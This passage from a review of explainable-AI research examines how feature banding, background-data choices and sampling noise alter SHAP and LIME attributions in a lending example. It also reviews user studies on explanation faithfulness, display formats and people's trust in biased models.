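Merging categories can shrink an attribution, as banding can. When Hwang and colleagues put White and Black people into one category, race became much less important in both tasks, and its importance fell close to zero in the insurance task. They suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that merging the categories diluted it. At least 98% of these explanations still passed the paper's fidelity check, which only tests whether the attributions add up to the same yes/no outcome as the original prediction. A lender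 that refuses anyone above 20% would refuse the 22-year-old at either 32% or 24%, so the misleading banded chart would pass too.

### Comparing the change with random noise

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared the effect of encoding age in bands with the random variation between runs of SHAP and LIME.

Patel trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from 1994 US census records whether people earned more than $50,000, and did not change it after training. The explanations covered only the 12 original features, although the forest used one-hot columns internally. For 120 people, Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bands, which were either equally wide or contained roughly equal numbers of people. Patel also explained the unchanged data several times with different random seeds and used the typical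 difference between these runs as a noise floor.

The table shows the typical change in the age attribution as a multiple of the method's own noise floor:

| Age bands | SHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.43 | 3.23 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.06 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.43 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.02 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
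| 5, equal numbers | 9.89 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.38 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

Banding changed SHAP's age attribution by more than the floor in all six conditions, and LIME's in two. SHAP's largest ratio of change to floor came from a change of only about two percentage points of predicted probability. LIME's ratios were low partly because its noise was about five times SHAP's on a common scale. Patel used the same seed before and after banding, while the floor compares different seeds, so LIME's low ratios don't rule out an effect of banding.

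Feature rankings changed little overall. The median rank correlation between the original and banded explanations was at least 0.979 in every condition, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same. Age was less stable, and with three equally wide bands it moved at least one place in the SHAP ranking for 80% of people.

A lender that checks only whether its decisions stay the same under a new encoding would miss most of these changes. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a SHAP change well above the noise while their predicted class stayed the same.

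By default, LIME's software sorts every continuous feature into quartile bands, so Patel had to turn this setting off to make a real comparison with exact ages.

### The same model at a different input

Patel also proved what SHAP explains when an analyst puts age bands in front of a frozen model:

SHAP(model with banding, applicant, background) = SHAP(model, banded applicant, banded background)

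Each case that SHAP runs through the model combines the applicant's features with those of someone in the background data, and the age comes from one or the other. Because banding changes only age, the model receives the same cases whether the analyst bands the ages before or after SHAP combines the features. Patel checked this on 12 people, and the two calculations gave identical results.

In the lending example, the 22-year-old's banded attribution of +2 is therefore the correct SHAP attribution for a 38-year-old compared with people whose average age is 42. The model was given a different age, and SHAP explained the model's output for that age, so Patel's result doesn't show that SHAP is unstable. It is a mistake, however, to present the chart as an explanation of the original prediction.

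The identity doesn't hold for LIME, which varies age in exact years and fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps. Patel suggests that the line may smooth out these steps, or that LIME's noise may hide an effect as large as SHAP's. SHAP also has to divide any change in the output among the features, whereas LIME can include it in the line's constant term. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

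### Why the two studies disagree about rankings

The length of the lists probably explains much of the difference between a shift of 20 places and almost none. In Patel's list of 12 features, age could move at most 11 places. A list with hundreds of one-hot columns is likely to contain many tiny attributions of similar size, so a small change in age's attribution can move it past many of them.

The 20-place shifts also came from retrained models. As a side test, Patel trained a second forest on five age bands, and the typical SHAP change was about twice as large as with the frozen forest. The type of model may also matter, since a forest that averages 200 trees could respond less sharply to age than XGBoost.

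Retraining can't explain the fall from first to fifth place, because the model was fixed. But that result is for one person, chosen to illustrate the problem, while Patel reports medians over 120 people. Rank correlation also stays high when a single feature moves several places. If age fell from first to fifth in a list of 12 and the features it passed each moved up one place, the correlation would still be 0.93. Patel's lowest median, 0.979, equals the correlation when one feature moves two places. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

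### Whom the applicant is compared with

Grouping ages into bands shifted the average age in the lending example by two years. Choosing different people as background data can shift the averages much more, and a feature's attribution changes sign when its average crosses the applicant's value.

In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) used the public Give Me Some Credit data to explain one borrower's score three times, each time against a different comparison group. Monthly income was the most important feature when they compared the borrower with all applicants, or only with those who repaid. When they compared the borrower with those who defaulted, past late payments and the share of available credit in use both mattered more than income, and the attribution for the share of credit in use changed sign. The borrower did default, so Woźnica and colleagues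 think a bank would learn most from the comparison with other defaulters, which shows why the model didn't rate the risk higher.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice matters in simulated lending. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant according to the model. Switching from one group to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. They picked out one applicant as an especially clear case:

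| | Applicant | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Has had an account 30 or more days overdue | Yes | 54% of the group | 100% of the group |
| Attribution of late payments | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution of credit use | | −0.07 | +1.14 |

The attributions are in log odds, the scale on which this model adds up risk. The refusal letter would mention late payments if the applicant were compared with the random group, but heavy use of credit if compared with the similar group, because everyone else in that group had also been late. Official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on refusal notices, describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as well as with all applicants, so lenders have some choice.

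Some lenders compare the applicant with a single reference point instead. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) reports that lenders commonly use values at or near the maximum for accepted applicants, and suggests that medians may be more reasonable. A reference point that varies with each refused applicant may be hard to explain to several customers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

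The choice doesn't always matter. *RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data instead of the full dataset makes a negligible difference when their distributions match. This is consistent with the lending results, where the groups differed in the features that needed explaining.

### Running the same explanation twice

Even after choosing a population, an analyst usually compares the applicant with a random sample from it. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background cases each time. They kept the model fixed and explained the original features instead of one-hot columns.

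One loan applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad credit risk. In one of five runs, the top three features in the explanation were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case, since the typical applicant in the same dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

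Explanations were much less stable on the Give Me Some Credit data. With a neural network, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons, against 4% in the first dataset. Using a larger background sample made the explanations more stable. The top three features changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background cases, but in 19% with 1,600. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

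Patel found much less noise, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between repeated SHAP runs. But Patel drew new combinations of features for each run and apparently reused the same 40 background cases. Drawing new background cases as well would probably increase the noise, and the smallest SHAP effects in the table might not exceed it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that summarising the background data as a set of typical cases, using a method called K-means, greatly reduced the differences between runs but moved the explanations away from those based on the full training data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data version in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-means and 6% with ordinary random samples. Rerunning an explanation therefore can't show whether the background data represent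 the intended population.

Retraining the model with a new random seed also changed the explanations, generally more than resampling the background did on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones.

### What to report with an attribution

A lender should record at least the following beside each chart:

- the feature values the model received, the values used for the explanation, and any columns the analyst grouped
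- who is in the background data, how many cases there are and how the analyst chose them
- how much each attribution and its rank varied over repeated runs, including new background samples

Hwang, Lee and colleagues give an example of the last item. For the applicant with the unstable explanation, they list the median and range of each feature's attribution, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it reached the top three. Savings, for example, ranked between first and fourth, and credit history between third and eleventh. One run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs for one loan file would take less than a minute.

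The lender should also check that the base value and the attributions add up to the score the applicant received. For the 22-year-old, the values in the banded chart add up to 18 + 2 + 4 = 24%, but the model predicted 32%. The gap shows that the chart explains the prediction for a different input. This check can't detect an unsuitable background group, because SHAP attributions add up to the prediction whichever group the analyst chooses.

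## Whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful

A loan officer can learn nothing about a model from a chart that passes all of these checks. Researchers who rank explanation methods by faithfulness usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. Testing this assumption requires explanations whose faithfulness researchers can control and a way to measure understanding.

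### Forward simulation

Researchers often measure understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, as they did in the apartment-price experiments. Suppose a bank shows a loan officer 20 past applications with their charts. The officer guesses whether the model approved each one and then learns the answer. After these training trials, the officer completes 20 test trials without learning the answers. The score is the share of correct guesses in the test.

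If the model approved half of the test cases, a person who guesses will score 50% on average. A score well above that shows that the officer has learned something that predicts the model's output. A very good score is unlikely to be luck, since a person who guesses gets 16 or more out of 20 right less than 1% of the time.

A good score may, however, reflect what people already knew rather than what the explanations taught them. An experienced loan officer expects a model to refuse people with missed payments, and might score 80% without seeing any charts. A study therefore needs either a comparison group without explanations or a task that participants know nothing about beforehand. The explanation can also reveal the answer. An officer could get every answer right by adding up the base value and bars of each SHAP chart, and still be unable to predict the model's decision on an application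 without a chart.

Nor does a good score show that the person can describe the model's rule or would make better decisions with its help.

### An experiment with four levels of faithfulness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the faithfulness of explanations in controlled steps. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, for a task where prior knowledge did not help. In each trial, participants saw a jagged line, like an unlabelled share price chart, and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B.

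The researchers added a peak to every class A line and a valley to every class B line, each covering 30 of the line's 200 points. The rest of the line varied at random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A coloured overlay, designed to look like the output of an attribution method, marked the part of the line that the AI's decision was based on. Both peaks and valleys could appear anywhere, so the overlay's position did not reveal the class, and participants had to look at the shape of the line under the colour.

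The researchers used a rule they had written themselves instead of a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by a chosen amount. They slid the highlighted area sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true peak or valley. The overlay looked equally convincing at every level. Each participant saw only one level, in 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it.

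| Overlap with the true cause | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Less faithful explanations reduced understanding. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55% than in the group that saw perfect highlights.

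The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with either a serious loss of understanding or none. Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ in faithfulness by about 15 points, so a lender choosing between two methods can't tell from this experiment whether the more faithful one would help its officers.

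As faithfulness fell from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more (two extra mistakes in 20 trials). They interpret this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% faithfulness, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% faithfulness was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a further fall of 10 points would have put it below that level. A steady decline that levelled off at the guessing rate would produce the same result. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% faithfulness (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points), although only the second fall was statistically significant.

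A 30% shift may have done so much damage because participants had to discover the rule from 20 examples. The highlight still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have applied it. But the highlight also included some of the random line beside the peak, which may have suggested other rules, such as a rising trend.

### Those who learned the rule and those who didn't

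In the group with perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the test trials right, while many of the others stayed near 50%. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

The experiment doesn't show why more than half of the people with perfect highlights fell short of 80%. The highlights showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. When Baer and colleagues later asked what pattern the AI had used, 23 people across the four groups mentioned only the coloured areas, not the line underneath. These people may not have understood what the highlights were for.

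Only 37 of the 200 participants named peaks and valleys as the rule. In the group with perfect highlights, 12 of the 14 who named the rule scored at least 80%. But of the 23 people in that group who scored that well, nine described the wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to respond to the right shapes without being able to put the rule into words. At 85% overlap, naming the rule was a weaker sign of a high score, since 9 of the 17 people who named it scored below 80%. Some of them may not have fully understood the rule, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer.

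A loan officer could be in the same position as those nine people, able to predict which applications the model will refuse but wrong about the reason. The officer would then give applicants the wrong advice.

### Whether people know how well they understand

Participants also rated how well they understood the AI. In the group with perfect highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. So did 40% of the group with 70% overlap and 37% of the group with 55% overlap, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI's decisions.

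Baer and colleagues examined how accuracy correlated with five ratings, including how helpful and how complete the explanations seemed. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with perfect highlights, but most were close to zero in the other three groups.

The correlations at 70% and 55% overlap are low partly because most of the variation in those groups' scores was luck, which no questionnaire could predict. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation on a 20-trial test would have been about 11 points, and the actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5. The result at 85% is more worrying, because some people in that group had learned to predict the AI and their ratings still mostly failed to reflect it.

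Even with perfect highlights, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who scored at least 80%. Among the other 28 people, the correlations were around zero. These subgroups are small, but if the pattern holds, when a bank asks its officers whether they understand the charts, the answers will be least informative for the officers who need help most.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy in an older experiment. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

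### Why earlier image studies found little connection

Earlier studies compared the faithfulness scores of existing explanation methods with people's performance and found almost no relationship. These results don't contradict the experiment with the jagged lines, because the studies could not separate the effect of faithfulness from the effects of other differences between the methods.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. The correlation between people's accuracy and three common heatmap scores never exceeded 0.22, and for most combinations of method and dataset it was close to zero.

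These scores measure how well the heatmap matches a box a person drew around the object. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap should mark the background if the classifier relies on it. The heatmaps also made little difference to how well people did the task. On ImageNet photographs, people averaged 72.4% without a heatmap and 72.6% with one from Grad-CAM. They averaged 72.1% with heatmaps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object regardless of the classifier. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves. If heatmaps hardly affect people's answers, making them more faithful can't change the answers much.

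In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used forward simulation with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied images along with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps, so that a heatmap could not reveal the answer. One group trained with dummy heatmaps unrelated to the classifier.

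Whether the heatmaps helped depended on the task:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last of three tests, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had trained without heatmaps and 61.4% for those with dummy ones.
- Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to a non-expert. Here the gain was smaller, with 86.3% for SmoothGrad, 78.6% without heatmaps and 80.2% with dummy ones.
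- On photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that a classifier often confused, none of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues also gave each method a faithfulness score based on a deletion test. This score had a weak and possibly negative relationship with how much the method helped people. Usefulness also varied by task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for the wolves and among the most useful for the leaves.

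A comparison like this can't isolate faithfulness, because the six methods also produce maps that look different. Grad-CAM marks a soft blob, while plain gradients scatter dots over the image. If the more faithful maps are also harder to read, faithfulness will appear to reduce understanding. In the husky task, the simplest maps tended to be the most useful. Deletion scores also depend on the values that replace the deleted pixels, so the ranking by faithfulness may be wrong. Baer and colleagues add that the methods in such studies often differ too little in faithfulness to produce a detectable effect on people.

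Another disadvantage of images is that people already know what foxes and wolves look like. In the two animal tasks, Colin and colleagues therefore made the classifier wrong in half of the examples, so that someone who simply named the animal would predict its answers badly. *HIVE* (2021), another framework for testing visual explanations, hides the names of the classes for a similar reason.

The fox result suggests that some failures have little to do with faithfulness. Like an attention map, a heatmap over a fox's ears shows which part of the image the classifier used, but not whether it responded to their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Similarly, a perfect highlight on a jagged line marks the place but doesn't show that the direction of the bump matters. On a loan officer's screen,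 a bar labelled "employment" could be entirely faithful and still not show whether the applicant's problem is a recent job change or a seasonal contract.

The experiment with the jagged lines separates faithfulness from appearance, but it is less realistic. Real attribution methods make errors other than shifting a highlight sideways, and real models rarely use such a simple rule. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the poor results at 70% and 55% overlap could mean that those highlights were useless, or that they drew attention away from a peak that people might otherwise have noticed.

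### Wrong explanations for right advice

A loan officer normally sees a model's prediction and its explanation together, so a bad explanation can make a correct prediction less useful. Two experiments tested this by pairing correct predictions with explanations that didn't fit them. Both measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people to each name the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Of these participants, 83 qualified as experts on a short test. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or three similar photographs. The AI's answer was right for half of the birds, and the explanation was right for half of the birds the AI got right and half of those it got wrong.

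An explanation counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, for instance if the text described a grey head that the species doesn't have, or if the photographs showed other species. A wrong explanation could still be faithful, since the AI may have relied on a resemblance to those other species.

People who started with a wrong answer were less likely to switch to the AI's right answer if its explanation was wrong. The effect came mainly from the photographs. Non-experts switched 26 percentage points less often when the photographs didn't fit, but only 3 points less often when the text didn't fit. Someone who doesn't know the species can easily notice a row of mismatched birds but miss a false detail in a sentence.

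An explanation that matches the AI's answer can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When experts had identified the bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were inconsistent with the AI's answer. They did so only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly named.

These opposite effects may explain why the researchers found no direct effect of the explanation's correctness on overall accuracy. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so an explanation that makes people less willing to follow the AI leads them to reject some right answers as well as some wrong ones.

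In *Don’t be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied what people retain from AI support after it ends. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Participants classified 12 buildings with one of four kinds of support, and then six more on their own. The AI's advice was always right. A language model wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers instructed it to give reasons that didn't match the style it had named.

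| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy later, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While working with the AI, people who saw wrong explanations did worse than those who saw correct ones, even though everyone could have scored 100% by accepting its advice. The gap was still about nine points when they later worked alone. The researchers call this a misinformation effect that outlasts the collaboration.

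The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than that description suggests. After correction for multiple comparisons, the later gap had a p-value of 0.085, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold, although the researchers count it as significant. The group with wrong explanations did about as well as the group with advice alone, both during the collaboration and afterwards, and did better than people who had no AI. Judging by accuracy, wrong explanations seem to have deprived people of the benefit of correct ones, rather than leaving them worse off than no explanation would have.

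The participants' written descriptions of the three styles give some evidence that wrong explanations harmed understanding. A language model scored the descriptions, with 100% for a complete and correct answer. The group with wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, significantly below the 62.4% of the group that received only advice. The group with correct explanations averaged 60.0%, which was not significantly different from the group with wrong explanations.

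Trainee loan officers might be affected in the same way. A trainee who approves the right applications because the model is good may still learn some wrong reasons from reading its poor explanations every day, and then rely on those reasons when the model can't score a case.

### Explanations that match what people already believe

People usually can't check whether an explanation is faithful, but they can see whether it agrees with what they know. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether faithfulness or this agreement matters more to people. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors a series of images with heatmaps, and asked whether they would recommend the model behind each one. Every heatmap came with a very high or very low score for how faithfully it described the model. It marked either the part of the image an expert would look at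 or an irrelevant part.

Answers ran from −2 (reject the model) to +2 (recommend it). The table shows how much the doctors' average answer for chest X-rays rose with each change:

| Change | Held constant | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap marks the relevant part instead of an irrelevant one | High faithfulness score | 1.81 |
| Heatmap marks the relevant part instead of an irrelevant one | Low faithfulness score | 1.11 |
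| Faithfulness score is high instead of low | Relevant part marked | 0.82 |
| Faithfulness score is high instead of low | Irrelevant part marked | 0.11 |

The only statistically significant effects were the two from where the heatmap pointed. One doctor wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats", by which the doctor meant the faithfulness scores.

It is sensible for a doctor to reject a model if a faithful heatmap shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the lung. When the faithfulness score is very low, the heatmap gives little information about what the model used, so its position should hardly affect the doctor's trust. The second row of the table shows that doctors mistakenly relied on it anyway, and their trust changed by more than one step on the scale.

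Knowing how to do a task seems to make people judge a model by where its heatmap falls. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The students then judged models that did this task mainly by whether the heatmap marked the right part of the wing. The doctors, who didn't know where to look, paid more attention to the faithfulness score. When both groups had learned to recognise a different butterfly, both judged the models by the heatmap's position.

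Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak and comes mainly from the butterfly task. The students' trust in the X-ray models hardly changed with either factor. The study was also small and used invented heatmaps. Loan officers rarely see a faithfulness score, so they may only be able to judge an explanation by whether it agrees with their own experience.

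Studies of working clinicians support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared dermatologists' own reasons for a diagnosis with the reasons an AI gave. When a dermatologist and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the dermatologist trusted the AI slightly more if their reasons overlapped (correlation 0.087). In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking about a case. Four valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view, and one senior doctor said a plausible explanation would be a reason to reconsider.

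*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that even its own researchers, when looking through their saliency maps before a study, judged the maps to be good if they highlighted the words the researchers would have chosen. The paper calls this "explanation confirmation bias."

The same bias can affect which explanation method performs best in a user study. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) evaluated explanations for models that process text. People can often guess what a good model will answer just by reading the text, so the researchers added poorer models and examples designed to fool a model, where such guesses fail. These controls changed their conclusions about which methods performed best.

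Making explanations more plausible to people doesn't reliably make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested methods for training image classifiers to rely on evidence that people consider relevant. Some methods made the explanations more plausible but improved faithfulness less consistently. Another made the classifier rely less on misleading shortcuts in the images but also made its explanations less faithful.

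## How charts, numbers and wording change what people conclude

People can draw different conclusions from the same explanation, depending on how a designer presents it. A lender's software could show a loan officer one set of attributions as stacked bars, a coloured table or a few sentences. Each format makes some facts easier to see than others.

### Six common displays

Take the applicant with a predicted 23% chance of default. Suppose the average prediction is 14%, three missed payments add 9 points, a modest income adds 3, and eight years in the same job take away 3. The officer might see any of these displays:

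| Display | What the officer sees | What the officer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall plot | Bars stacked end to end, from the average of 14% to the prediction of 23% | What the risk would be with other inputs |
| Force plot | One long bar, in which red parts that raise the risk meet blue parts that lower it at 23% | The same, and the order in which small parts matter |
| Bar chart in the style of LIME | A bar for each feature, next to the predicted probability and a table of the applicant's details | How the bars lead to the probability |
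| Table in the style of ELI5, a software package | A row for each feature with its contribution, in a colour that shows size and direction | The probability, because the rows add up to a score on another scale |
| What-if curves | A curve for each feature, showing the risk at other values of that feature while the rest stay the same | Which feature matters most, judging by how far each curve rises and falls |
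| If-then rule | "If missed payments are above 2 and income is below €30,000, refuse", with the share of cases in which this holds | How much each feature contributes, and what the features outside the rule do |

The first four displays show attributions, so a waterfall plot would look the same for Models A and B from earlier, which had identical SHAP values. Their what-if curves would differ, because those curves show each model's output without the steady income.

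A waterfall plot needs a single number per feature. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) points out that the ordinary version therefore can't explain a model with three or more possible outcomes, such as approving, refusing or referring an application. The paper proposes an extended version.

### One biased loan model in six displays

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested these six displays in online surveys. Their experiments had 818 participants in total, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that recommended approving or refusing loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

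In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one type of display for the same seven scenarios. Three scenarios showed a male loan applicant, three showed a female applicant, and one showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got opposite answers. Participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed towards approval or rejection. They also answered questions about bias and trust.

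The researchers used the same feature order and contribution values in every display, with SHAP's order as the default. The LIME chart's score is therefore evidence about LIME's layout but not about the LIME method.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
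| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| What-if curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| If-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw the two displays they understood least. Among individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust.

The what-if curves and the rules differ from the other four displays in content as well as form. Only the other four show the size and direction of each feature's contribution, which two of the three comprehension questions were about. Participants weren't asked what would happen if the applicant worked longer hours, which the curves show directly. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that what-if curves aren't meant to show importance. The gap between 41.2 and 23.0 is therefore mostly due to whether the display contained the answers.

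Comparing the waterfall and force plots is a better test of the effect of presentation, because both show the same information. People understood the two almost equally well, but those who saw the force plot perceived more bias and had less trust. About 73 people saw each display, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

Perceived bias seems to explain why people who understood the model better also trusted it less. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which multiply to 0.63 fewer points of trust per point of comprehension. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant link with trust.

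This analysis alone can't establish the cause, partly because the measures overlap. The perceived-bias score includes whether participants agree that the model "is fair", and someone who distrusts the model for any reason may disagree with that statement.

When the researchers asked which parts of the display helped people understand it, 186 people named colour as the most useful. Only 16 named the base value, and 52 called it the least useful. Yet an officer needs the base value to check that a SHAP chart adds up to the score the applicant received.

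### Three experiments on cause and effect

Kaufman and colleagues then changed the display or the model and measured what happened. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if curves show the size and direction of each effect when the user points at them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| A fairer model replaces the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
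| The display adds what-if curves, instead of leaving out the axes to look simpler | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a new model that had to approve men and women at similar rates, and older and younger people at similar rates. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the biased model. The experiments on display design used only the biased model.

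The results show that a display can change people's trust in a model even when the model stays the same. They are consistent with people trusting the model less because they notice its bias, but the researchers' changes to the screen or the model could also have affected trust in other ways.

### Whether lower trust is a failure

When a model is this biased, a fall in trust is a good result. A lender that chose the display people trusted most would pick the what-if curves, which also made people least likely to perceive bias.

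The experiment with the fairer model supports this view, because trust rose when the model's behaviour improved. But adding what-if curves to the biased model's display raised trust almost half as much as that improvement did. A trust score alone can't show whether people have judged the model correctly. A better measure is how much more people trust a fair model than a biased one when they see both with the same display. Kaufman and colleagues made that comparison for only one display.

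Lower trust also doesn't prove that people have found the model's bias. One question asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", and participants could answer yes just by seeing "sex" in the list of features. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it included features such as sex and age. If a lender removed sex but kept a closely correlated feature, its charts would no longer show "sex", so people might notice the bias less often.

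Self-interest affected trust more than any of the displays did. Participants trusted the model more if they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one. Together, these beliefs were associated with trust 1.26 standard deviations higher. An applicant's satisfaction with an explanation may therefore mostly reflect the decision.

### Accurate details that hide discrimination

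Designers can also raise trust in a bad model by surrounding its predictions with accurate but irrelevant information. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested an extreme case, a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. The model used no other information.

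The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing else, while another also saw accuracy statistics. For the last group, the researchers added profiles of three similar candidates and histograms of the candidate's scores.

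Each addition was correct but misleading. The model's accuracy of 93.7% sounds high but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody will pass. The histograms showed grades and test scores, which suggested that the model used them. The examples of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

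People given all the extra information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. They were also more satisfied with the explanation. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their errors in judging candidates, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. This share tends to rise whenever people agree with a model more, so it isn't separate evidence of harm.

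The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. The group with the least information gave a rating of 3.9 out of 7 for fairness across race, compared with 4.8 in both of the other groups. Ratings for gender bias, bias in general and ethics didn't differ significantly between groups. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody correctly described what the model used.

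The study was small, and some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable, because grades and the results of similar candidates help predict who will pass. But the result shows that checking whether each item in an explanation is correct isn't enough. In the first section's terms, the explanation was sound but badly incomplete. None of the groups saw how much the model relied on each feature, and a single bar labelled "race and gender" might have exposed its reliance on them.

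### Charts compared with text

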